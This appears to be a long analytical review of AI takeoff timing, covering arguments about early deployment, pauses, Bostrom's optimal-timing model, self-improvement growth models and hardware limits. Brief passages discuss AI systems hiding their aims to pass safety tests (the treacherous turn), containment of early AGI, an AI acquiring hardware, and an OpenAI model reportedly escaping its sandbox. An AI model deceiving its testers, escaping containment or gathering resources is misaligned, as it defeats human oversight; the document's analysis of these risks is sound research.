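If pushing ahead lengthens takeoff by two years, it yields slightly more safety work than waiting, even though superintelligence arrives three years sooner. If it lengthens takeoff by only one year, it yields less. In general, if pushing ahead gives up *a* years before early AGI and adds *b* years of takeoff, and a year of takeoff is worth *r* earlier years, it yields more safety work only when *r* × *b* is greater than *a*. Here *a* is five and *b* is two, so a year of takeoff has to be worth more than two and a half earlier years.

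Nobody has measured *r*, so researchers can only guess at it. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post puts it at about ten for alignment research, arguing that the field seemed stuck until GPT-3.5 and that several of its early assumptions proved wrong. At that value, pushing ahead would be better even with the shorter takeoff, by 33 units to 28. Another commenter estimates how much later time a pause would lose. If chips keep improving while research on algorithms stops, and the two contribute about equally to progress, then half of the progress that the pause was meant to prevent happens anyway. A pause that gained six months now would therefore lose three months later, and would be worth it only if *r* is below two.

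The idea that late time is worth more also has support outside OpenAI. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause but thinks that if one is impossible, careful companies should save whatever lead they have for the last moment, when they can do alignment research with AI close to superintelligence. That plan assumes a high *r* but doesn't require anyone to release early systems or hurry towards them.

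### Whether a company can make the trade

A commenter on the same post objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company mainly influences events by making AGI come sooner. One of the authors agrees that no one can simply choose it. A company that speeds up AGI is certain to lose years before it arrives, and can only predict that the takeoff will last longer in return.

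Another commenter defends the gamble with rough odds. In a world where alignment is hard and the technology permits a fast takeoff, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the average chance from 3 to 25 percent, and it is the better choice unless the first world is more than about 98 percent likely. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that acceleration improves survival tenfold in the second world. If it raised the chance there only from 5 to 6 percent, and both worlds were equally likely, accelerating would be no better than not accelerating.

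Early systems can also shorten takeoff directly. Coding assistants already speed up AI research, so a world that releases them as it goes will reach any level of capability sooner than one that keeps them unused. In another comment on Hadshar and Lintz's post, a reader objects on these grounds to their diagrams, which show a gradual path and a sudden one taking equally long to reach the top. But the reader adds, in Hadshar and Lintz's favour, that if early tools are held back, people will know less about AI, including how to make it safe, when it reaches dangerous capabilities.

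If a hardware overhang is the main worry, companies and governments could slow the production of chips instead of using them faster. Chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain spread over several countries, so a few participants could slow it for everyone. By early 2024, Altman was trying to raise money to expand the manufacture of AI chips. Critics asked why someone who feared a hardware overhang would want more chips sooner, and some concluded that the 2023 argument was a rationalisation of what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Altman's motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but a company following it would want algorithms to improve while the supply of chips grew slowly. A large new supply would weaken the reason for hurrying. Defenders of the argument could reply that developers would use the new chips as they were made, so no unused stock would build up. Progress would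 then stay continuous, but the defenders could no longer claim that a shortage of hardware will keep takeoff slow.

If most of the jump after AGI comes from better algorithms that run on existing chips, using every available chip beforehand would do little to slow the jump, and the extra experiments might help researchers find those algorithms sooner. A pause on large training runs has a similar weakness, because people can keep developing algorithms with small experiments, and the first large run after the pause would use all of their ideas at once. A pause that also stopped chip production and algorithmic research would create little overhang, but it would be much harder to enforce.

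### What early products do to rivals and investors

Most of these arguments concern building AI early. Hadshar and Lintz give a separate argument for releasing it early. If one company keeps its system private, another will probably release something similar after a delay, either because information leaks or because the other company makes the same progress independently. The public then sees a larger jump than it would have otherwise, and has had less practice with the intermediate steps.

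The argument assumes that the rival would have arrived at about the same time anyway. Critics say that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made that assumption false by showing competitors and investors how much people wanted such a product. The release may have shortened timelines while making coordination harder, although easier coordination was one of Altman's two reasons for thinking short timelines safer. OpenAI was aware of the danger and postponed the release of GPT-4 partly to reduce such acceleration.

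ChatGPT also changed politics. Alexander writes that AI safety advocates thought a global pause very unlikely until about 2023, and became more hopeful as the public realized what ChatGPT implied. A release can therefore shorten the time available by attracting rivals, but also make people more likely to act to lengthen it. There is no way to test which effect was larger in ChatGPT's case, but the extra competition followed almost at once and the global pause has not happened.

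The conditions that were supposed to make early coordination easy have since weakened. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. The hope that the leading companies would be unusually cautious has held up somewhat better, since both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own training in 2026. But if the reason to hurry was that a few Western companies could coordinate among themselves, much of that opportunity is gone.

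### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's treacherous turn is one of the best-known arguments against trusting early tests, but he has recently made a case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

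The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now. It assumes that the average person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

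Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. With 40 years left on average, a year's delay costs each person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs that loss. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a constant fraction of it each year. On Bostrom's mortality figures, if that fraction is 1 percent, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it is 10 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. At 50 percent it is just under four years, and at 90 percent about 20 months. The longest delays are therefore best when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible. (If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely lowers it, the model recommends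 never launching.)

The date also depends on other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike risking the years they already have, should generally wait longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should wait less.

Bostrom divides the time before launch at the point when AGI first becomes available. Before then, researchers have only weaker systems and theory, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have AGI itself, he expects weeks to months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate, and finally a long period in which little improves. With these rates, the best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

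This is the trade that Hadshar and Lintz describe, with a high value on time after AGI exists. But Bostrom's pause comes before wide release, and in his model researchers do most of their learning while examining the system under controlled conditions. A developer who followed his advice would hurry to build early AGI and then hold it back, so the paper supports rapid development much more than it supports early deployment. The plan also depends on someone being able to pause when the system is most valuable and rivals are close behind.

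Bostrom assumes the burst of progress without deriving it from evidence, though it is plausible because researchers can test the actual system instead of guessing at its design. A further version of the model adds safety tests. In it, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 80 percent of the time, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. Bostrom's earlier work raises a problem for this assumption, because a system capable of the treacherous turn he described there would pass. A short pause can reveal a great deal if tests work as the model assumes, but if the most dangerous systems hide their aims, some of the rapid progress in the first months might not be real.

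The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the values behind Bostrom's calculation. It leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and it measures length and quality of life instead of what people want. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also never mentions consent, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

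Bostrom has partial answers to these objections. He writes that his models don't by themselves imply any policy, and his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. He has also said that the simple model does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. But his conclusions depend heavily on counting only living people. The paper cites a 2003 article in which Bostrom showed that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who gives those generations much weight can accept all of his estimates about safety progress and still reject the advice to hurry.

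### Whether a pause would end in an AI winter

If early deployment uses up time, the obvious remedy is a pause, but Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret programmes, to less careful countries or to the military. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. Or a pause meant to be brief might become a permanent ban.

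*AI pause: the case for ASAP* responds directly to the worry about wasting a pause. It argues that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time. It also predicts that one successful pause would make another much more likely. That seems right for institutions, since a government that has built a system for monitoring training runs can use it again. It is less certain for public opinion, which might turn against pausing if the first pause was expensive and the danger still looked remote.

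The fear of a permanent stop came under debate in November 2026. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that a pause now "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest disappear. The post attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement of chips, which works slowly, and to investment, which works faster but depends on momentum and market mood and would be hard to restart after a stop. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so thinks humanity should go ahead while it can.

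Twenty days earlier, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, had rejected this kind of worry in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

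Grace's argument is persuasive against the idea that people would abandon AI forever, though restrictions on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes show that societies can hold back a technology for a long time. Those technologies offered much less money and military power than AI does. Her argument is weaker against a winter of 20 or 30 years, which would matter to someone who shares Bostrom's concern for people now alive. At the mortality rate he assumes, about half of them would die during a 30-year winter. Someone who mainly cares about the whole future of humanity would consider the same delay worthwhile if it made extinction even slightly less likely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose lives count, which better forecasts of investment would not settle.

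The fear that a pause would cause an AI winter is also hard to reconcile with the fear that it would create a hardware overhang. A large overhang builds up only if investors keep paying for chips that developers may not use for training. If a pause frightens those investors away, factories make fewer chips and less unused hardware accumulates. Better chip designs could still produce some overhang during a winter, but a pause is unlikely to cause both problems at full strength, so its opponents need to say which one they expect.

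It is also hard to combine wolajacy's argument with the pace claim. If investment drives AI forward in the short run, then a successful early release would bring dangerous systems closer by attracting investment, the same mechanism that makes a pause look so hard to reverse.

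## Mathematical models of the time between early and dangerous systems

Rushing to build AGI early helps only if takeoff then lasts long enough for people to use what they learn. Several groups have tried to calculate how long takeoff might last. Their models go back to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

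*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could do all of its own research and still improve more and more slowly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might run short of something that AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments.

### Software that improves itself

Modern versions of Good's argument mostly hold hardware fixed and ask how quickly software could improve by itself. Many of them adapt a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the software level, meaning the amount of AI research that a fixed stock of chips can do in a month. Let *I* be all the AI research that people and machines have done so far. The model assumes that

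A = I^r

Economists call *r* the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles once. When AI does all the research, the speed of research rises in step with the software level, so in suitable units

dI/dt = A

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI is now working twice as fast. The doubling therefore takes

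2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, each is slower.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At *r* = 1.2, the second needs 1.78 times as much research, but research goes twice as fast, so it takes about 5.3 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 38 months. At *r* = 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 8.1 months. The tenth alone takes seven years, and all ten take about 27 years. A fairly small change in *r*, which is uncertain, can therefore lengthen the gap from three years to decades.

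At *r* = 1.2 the model also predicts infinitely many doublings within 55 months. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop holding at some point. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research that produced it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, *r* = 1.07. On its central figures, AI has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staffs have grown about 2.4-fold, which correspond to logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86.

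The figure for efficiency is much less certain than the one for staff, and could be from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Tadepalli's preferred source tracks how much computing power open-weight models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better chips. It covers few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of how efficiently developers can train models. Training efficiency is easier to study, but it is a proxy, because the number of automated researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much computing power is needed to run them.

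Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of *r*. Two come from the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson (2025) put *r* between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) derived a central value of 1.2 from progress in computer vision. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision and language models. The model above, with a first doubling of six months, converts their values of *r* into the time ten doublings would take.

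| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range of *r* | Ten doublings at central *r* | Ten doublings across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | – | 15 months to 5 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 38 months | 15 months to 9,000 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10 years | 44 months to 270 years |
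| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months | 16 to 49 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 34 months | 19 months to 20 years |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 months | 17 months to 1,800 years |

The result of 1,800 years means that software progress would almost stop unless people added hardware or found another source of growth, and it is not a forecast. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which counts somewhat against a long gap. The only range entirely above 1 is for language models, the technology that matters most now. But most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, and several are so wide that they rule out almost nothing of interest.

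More data of the same kind may not help much. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* argues that experts still disagree mainly because existing work relies on flawed data and models. Staff, chips and efficiency have all grown quickly in the same few years, so it is hard to tell from the totals how much each contributed. A company could separate the effects of labour and computing by giving similar teams different amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such an experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive. They also suggest using AI in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

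### How much better AI speeds up research

The equation dI/dt = A assumes that doubling the software level doubles the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI has that effect now, when people still do much of the work. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark scores.

They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is about 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point. They estimate the actual gain at roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. At 9 percent, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. If the numbers of staff and chips stopped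 growing, each further doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

This is some evidence that the loop isn't yet strong enough to run away, but the comparison between 9 and 15 percent depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for all the methods used in building a model. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 42 percent at 1.5-fold. At tenfold it would fall to about 7 percent, and AI would already have crossed it.

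The growth of research effort is uncertain too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. If coding assistance already makes up a large part of the company's research effort, then effort has grown much faster than staff numbers, and *r* is lower. Cunningham and colleagues could not correct for this because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

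They also warn that the loop could run away briefly and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls only to 50.5 percent of the original, so efficiency nearly doubles, and then the process that AI cannot improve limits further progress. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

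An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result at once, and improve much more slowly at work with ambiguous or delayed feedback. That would lengthen the time between early and dangerous systems only for dangers that depend on the slower abilities. It would do little to delay AI-run cyberattacks, because a computer can often check quickly whether an attack works.

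### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Researchers with more time could choose their experiments better, or learn from small ones what they would otherwise learn from large ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a big training run to confirm it, the supply of chips will limit progress even with a million automated researchers.

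Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity between labour and chips is above 1, an explosion follows whenever *r* is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

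Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two inputs can probably replace each other. Whitfill and Wu obtained an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

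They then repeated the calculation on the assumption that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current models, so that research depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Those models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

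Suppose labour and chips matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies research labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. Effective research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, the error would matter little because it would affect every observation equally. If the fraction changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments badly so. Whitfill and Wu also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which cites a very different estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research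 and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A year after the first study, that paper still describes the evidence on substitution as inconclusive.

A shortage of chips would not necessarily preserve the gap, even if the elasticity were below 1. At 0.5, with labour and chips again equally important at the start, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. At 0.8, it could raise effort up to 16-fold. That isn't an explosion in the economists' sense, but it would compress four years of research into three months if none of the extra effort duplicated other work.

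### The years before full automation

The simple model begins when AI does all of the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model also covered the period before that. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks, then forecast how much more "effective compute" AI would need to do 100 percent of them than to do 20 percent. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

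Suppose AI needs 1,000 times more effective compute to go from doing 20 percent of the work to doing all of it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this takes three years. If AI that does part of the research raises the growth to thirtyfold a year, it takes about two. So in a model like this, AI shortens the gap before anyone has built a system that can do all of the work.

Davidson considered it a significant weakness that the model did not calculate whether the necessary investment would be profitable for companies. It assumed that spending would grow faster once enough of them noticed what AI could do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which automates more tasks. This automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Tasks that AI cannot yet do, limits on energy,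 and the cost of expanding factories quickly all slow this loop.

In *GATE*, a single benevolent planner makes all investment decisions and, by default, knows in advance how AI will develop. This helps explain why the default settings produce 23 percent economic growth in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* calls that figure extremely unlikely and describes optional settings that make the results less extreme. In one, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate, so they spend less. *GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow progress further.

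*GATE* mainly describes the approach to full automation, which matters more for the gap claim. In the model, training compute is useful chiefly because it increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, so it falls to zero once AI can do them all. Epoch accepts that the model is likely to predict poorly near that point and afterwards, which is when takeoff would happen.

The AI Futures Project has its own model of timelines and takeoff. Tadepalli groups the project's 2025 work with Forethought's because both combine research effort into a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality. If that were so, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

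Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves overall progress limited by the tasks humans still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the automated workforce never grows. A self-sustaining explosion needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

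The *r* of 1.07 given earlier is the return on efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. It mostly shows how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency gains. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

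These models are not independent, because Tadepalli takes the figure for how well one research task can substitute for another (0.61) from *GATE*. Models of this type base such figures on how capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so it cannot show whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would stop an explosion.

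### The fast-takeoff dilemma

In all of these models, intelligence adds to research effort. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) asks how much faster a more intelligent researcher could be when every idea still has to be tested, and argues that people who expect a very fast takeoff face a dilemma.

In Luuk's simulation, an agent tests ideas from a pool of useful and useless ones, and its successes open up further ideas. Intelligence is the chance that the agent picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. This chance is 10 percent for an ordinary agent and 90 percent for a superintelligent one, but both take the same time to carry out a test.

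When Luuk adds no useless ideas to the pool, the superintelligent agent finishes only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. With three useless ideas for every potentially useful one, it finishes 7.5 times as fast. This increase is almost entirely because the ordinary agent slows down. The superintelligent agent needs 13 steps instead of 12.

Intelligence therefore gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and Luuk argues that hard searches in the physical world also require slow experiments. In a scenario where each test takes 100 times as long, even an agent that always chooses the best idea needs 902 units of time instead of about nine. A superintelligence trying to invent a new manufacturing technology might waste far fewer experiments than people do but still have to wait months for the results it needed.

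The dilemma is much weaker for AI research. The advantage becomes large because many ideas are useless, not because tests are slow, and software research can combine many useless ideas with quick tests. In Luuk's digital scenario, which has no slow tests, the superintelligent agent is 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one, and Luuk accepts that takeoff could be fast in such domains. Large training runs take time, but that is the compute bottleneck again, and its strength is unknown.

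The size of the advantage also follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence. If an ordinary agent picks the best idea 10 percent of the time, no agent can pick it more than ten times as often. If the ordinary agent picks it only 0.9 percent of the time, the superintelligent agent's advantage reaches 55-fold. Nobody knows which number describes human researchers. The agents also don't become more intelligent as they work, so the simulation doesn't include recursive self-improvement.

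Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that deferral would leave enough time for safety work. Luuk defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts a couple of weeks at most. Physical experiments that take months are a good reason to doubt that AI could transform the world so quickly, but a developer that needs five years for its safety work will still run out of time if takeoff lasts one year.

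The simulation better supports a different way of lengthening the gap, which is to require authorisation, with a fixed delay, for some steps. In the digital scenario, this reduces the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The delays slow the superintelligent agent proportionally more because it wastes so little time otherwise. However, somebody would have to impose the delays, and competitors who skipped them would move faster.

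### How long a gap the models allow

Whether the gap between early AGI and a dangerous system is long enough depends on how many doublings separate them, as well as on whether software progress becomes explosive. Growth models don't contain the number of doublings, because they describe efficiency and research output, while danger depends on what a system can do and what it tries to do. A dangerous system might be three doublings beyond early AGI, or more than ten.

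Hardware matters as well. The 27-year figure assumes that nobody adds a single chip to AI research in all that time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the hardware available for research grows more slowly than that and doubles once a year. With a first doubling of software that would take six months on fixed hardware, the simple model gives these times:

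| Returns *r* | Three doublings, fixed hardware | Three doublings, growing hardware | Ten doublings, fixed hardware | Ten doublings, growing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 months | 11 months | 38 months | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months | 12 months | 60 months | 26 months |
| 0.7 | 25 months | 15 months | 27 years | 51 months |

The company in the earlier example had five years of safety work to do after it finished its early AGI. It has time to spare in only one case in the table, which combines low returns, many doublings and no new hardware. With returns of exactly 1, ten doublings and no new hardware, it would finish the work just as the dangerous system arrived. If hardware keeps growing, it runs out of time in every row, including the one where software never explodes.

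The longest gaps in these models depend on the assumption that hardware stays fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a takeoff of a few months, because chip factories take longer than that to build, but poor for a takeoff of decades. Low returns to research would therefore support the gap claim much more strongly if governments also limited the supply of chips, or if money for new chips ran out.

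The six months for the first doubling is also an assumption. If early AGI could run in enough copies to complete it in one month, all the fixed-hardware times would shrink to a sixth, and ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take about four and a half years. If the first doubling took two years, the fixed-hardware times would be four times longer, and ten doublings would take more than 12 years even at *r* = 1.2. A strong compute bottleneck could slow the first doubling that much, so the models don't rule out a long gap. But they do show that anyone who expects one needs a reason to believe in slow early progress or scarce hardware, as well as in diminishing returns.

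No one can yet check these calculations against a real takeoff, because none has happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers challenge the assumptions of influential takeoff models, with the kind of scrutiny that climate models receive, and compare the models' predictions with events as evidence accumulates.

A developer could learn more about *r* once takeoff had begun, but the information would come late. On fixed hardware, the second doubling takes 5.3 months if *r* is 1.2 and 8.1 months if it is 0.7. The developer would need about a year to see the difference, and would have to measure efficiency much more accurately than anyone does now. By then, if *r* were 1.2, nearly a third of the time to the tenth doubling would have passed.

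## Measurements of hardware: who can run advanced AI, and for how long that stays limited

In the growth models, chips limit how fast AI can improve. Chips also limit how many copies of an early AGI can run and how many people can afford one, so supporters of deferral sometimes argue that scarce hardware would keep early AGI harmless.

### The hardware-bound argument

The argument depends on the assumption that researchers will know the algorithm for human-level AI well before anyone has the hardware to run it. One reason to think so is that the brains of mice, dogs and people seem to differ mainly in scale. Another is that an AI as capable as a dog would be valuable, so companies would build one and spend billions making it efficient before they could build anything as capable as a person. The first human-level AI would then come from a large company after years of training. It would need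 a platform costing $10 million or more, think at roughly human speed, and get faster only as chips improved. If chips double in speed every 18 months, the AI would become ten times faster in five years.

If this is right, change would take years. People would already have found the easy improvements, and the first AI would be no better than they are at finding the hard ones. The AI would also be easy to contain. Its owner could disconnect the machine from every network, and the AI would have too little computing power to invent a way of sending signals unknown to science.

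Even people who accept the argument doubt that containment would last. A competitor might already have a trading program on the internet that is allowed to spend its profits on more hardware, and sealing a machine in another laboratory would not stop it. Developers now sell access to most of their best models over the internet, and one unreleased OpenAI model has escaped its sandbox.

Like MIRI, critics of the argument doubt that progress would slow at the human level. Chess programs passed that level even though their programmers had become no smarter. The first human-level AI could read all of mathematics and computer science, and then its own source code, whereas the first humans had to invent counting and writing before they could invent anything else.

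### Why a training cluster can run many copies

A more damaging reply uses the argument's own assumptions. If chips double in speed every 18 months, a developer with a fixed budget can get the most computing done by a given date by buying its machine about two years beforehand, since an earlier machine would be too slow and a later one would have too little time to run. So the first human-level AI will have trained for about two years. If it needs 20 years of experience, as a person does, the machine must run it at ten times human speed. If the developer trained 100 versions side by side and kept the best, the same hardware could then run 100 copies of it, each at ten times human speed.

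Supporters of the hardware-bound argument answer that 20 years is too many, because a three-year-old is already intelligent and young people spend much of their time asleep or watching television. If the AI needed only three years of experience, it would run at just one and a half times human speed. But the hardware needed for the 100 versions would still be enough to run 100 copies.

Current language models learn from text instead of living through subjective years, but similar arithmetic applies to them. Take a model with *N* parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which trains on *D* tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and producing one token takes roughly 2*N*. The computing used for training could therefore produce

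6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

tokens, three times as many as the model trained on. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. It could then produce 900 billion tokens a day. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as people speak, produces 4.3 million a day, so the cluster has enough arithmetic for about 208,000 copies. Chips do this work less efficiently than training because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If they are only a tenth as efficient, the cluster can still run about 21,000 copies.

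The hardware-bound argument still holds if an early AGI gets its ability from very long reasoning. If it has to write 1,000 times as much as the calculation assumes to match one skilled person, the 21,000 copies would do the work of only 21 people until someone made the system more efficient. This is possible, since reasoning models already write a great deal before they answer.

The $10 million platform is also tiny by current standards. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If each copy needed its own platform, $38 billion would buy enough for 3,800 copies. The high cost of training keeps most people from building an early AGI, but it also means that whoever does build one will probably have enough hardware to run a large workforce of copies.

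### How fast the hardware is growing

The hardware-bound argument accounts for better chips but not for many more of them. Doubling every 18 months is about 1.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew even faster in 2023, about sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for hardware. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

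Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than plain computing capacity. Agents depend on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, as well as on how much arithmetic they can do. Using an index that includes all three, Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the world's hardware could run 10,000 copies of an early AGI on the day it was finished, and capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it could run 46,000 copies after one year, 212,000 after two and nearly a million after three, even if the software didn't improve.

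That rate will probably fall. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, spending has to grow about 1.6-fold a year for sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold. At that rate, annual spending would reach nearly $4 trillion after three years. Investors might pay that for AGI, but they have less reason to if early systems disappoint. But a slowdown would not make computing power scarce again, because the chips already sold would keep working. Even if sales stopped growing, each quarter would add as much computing power as the last.

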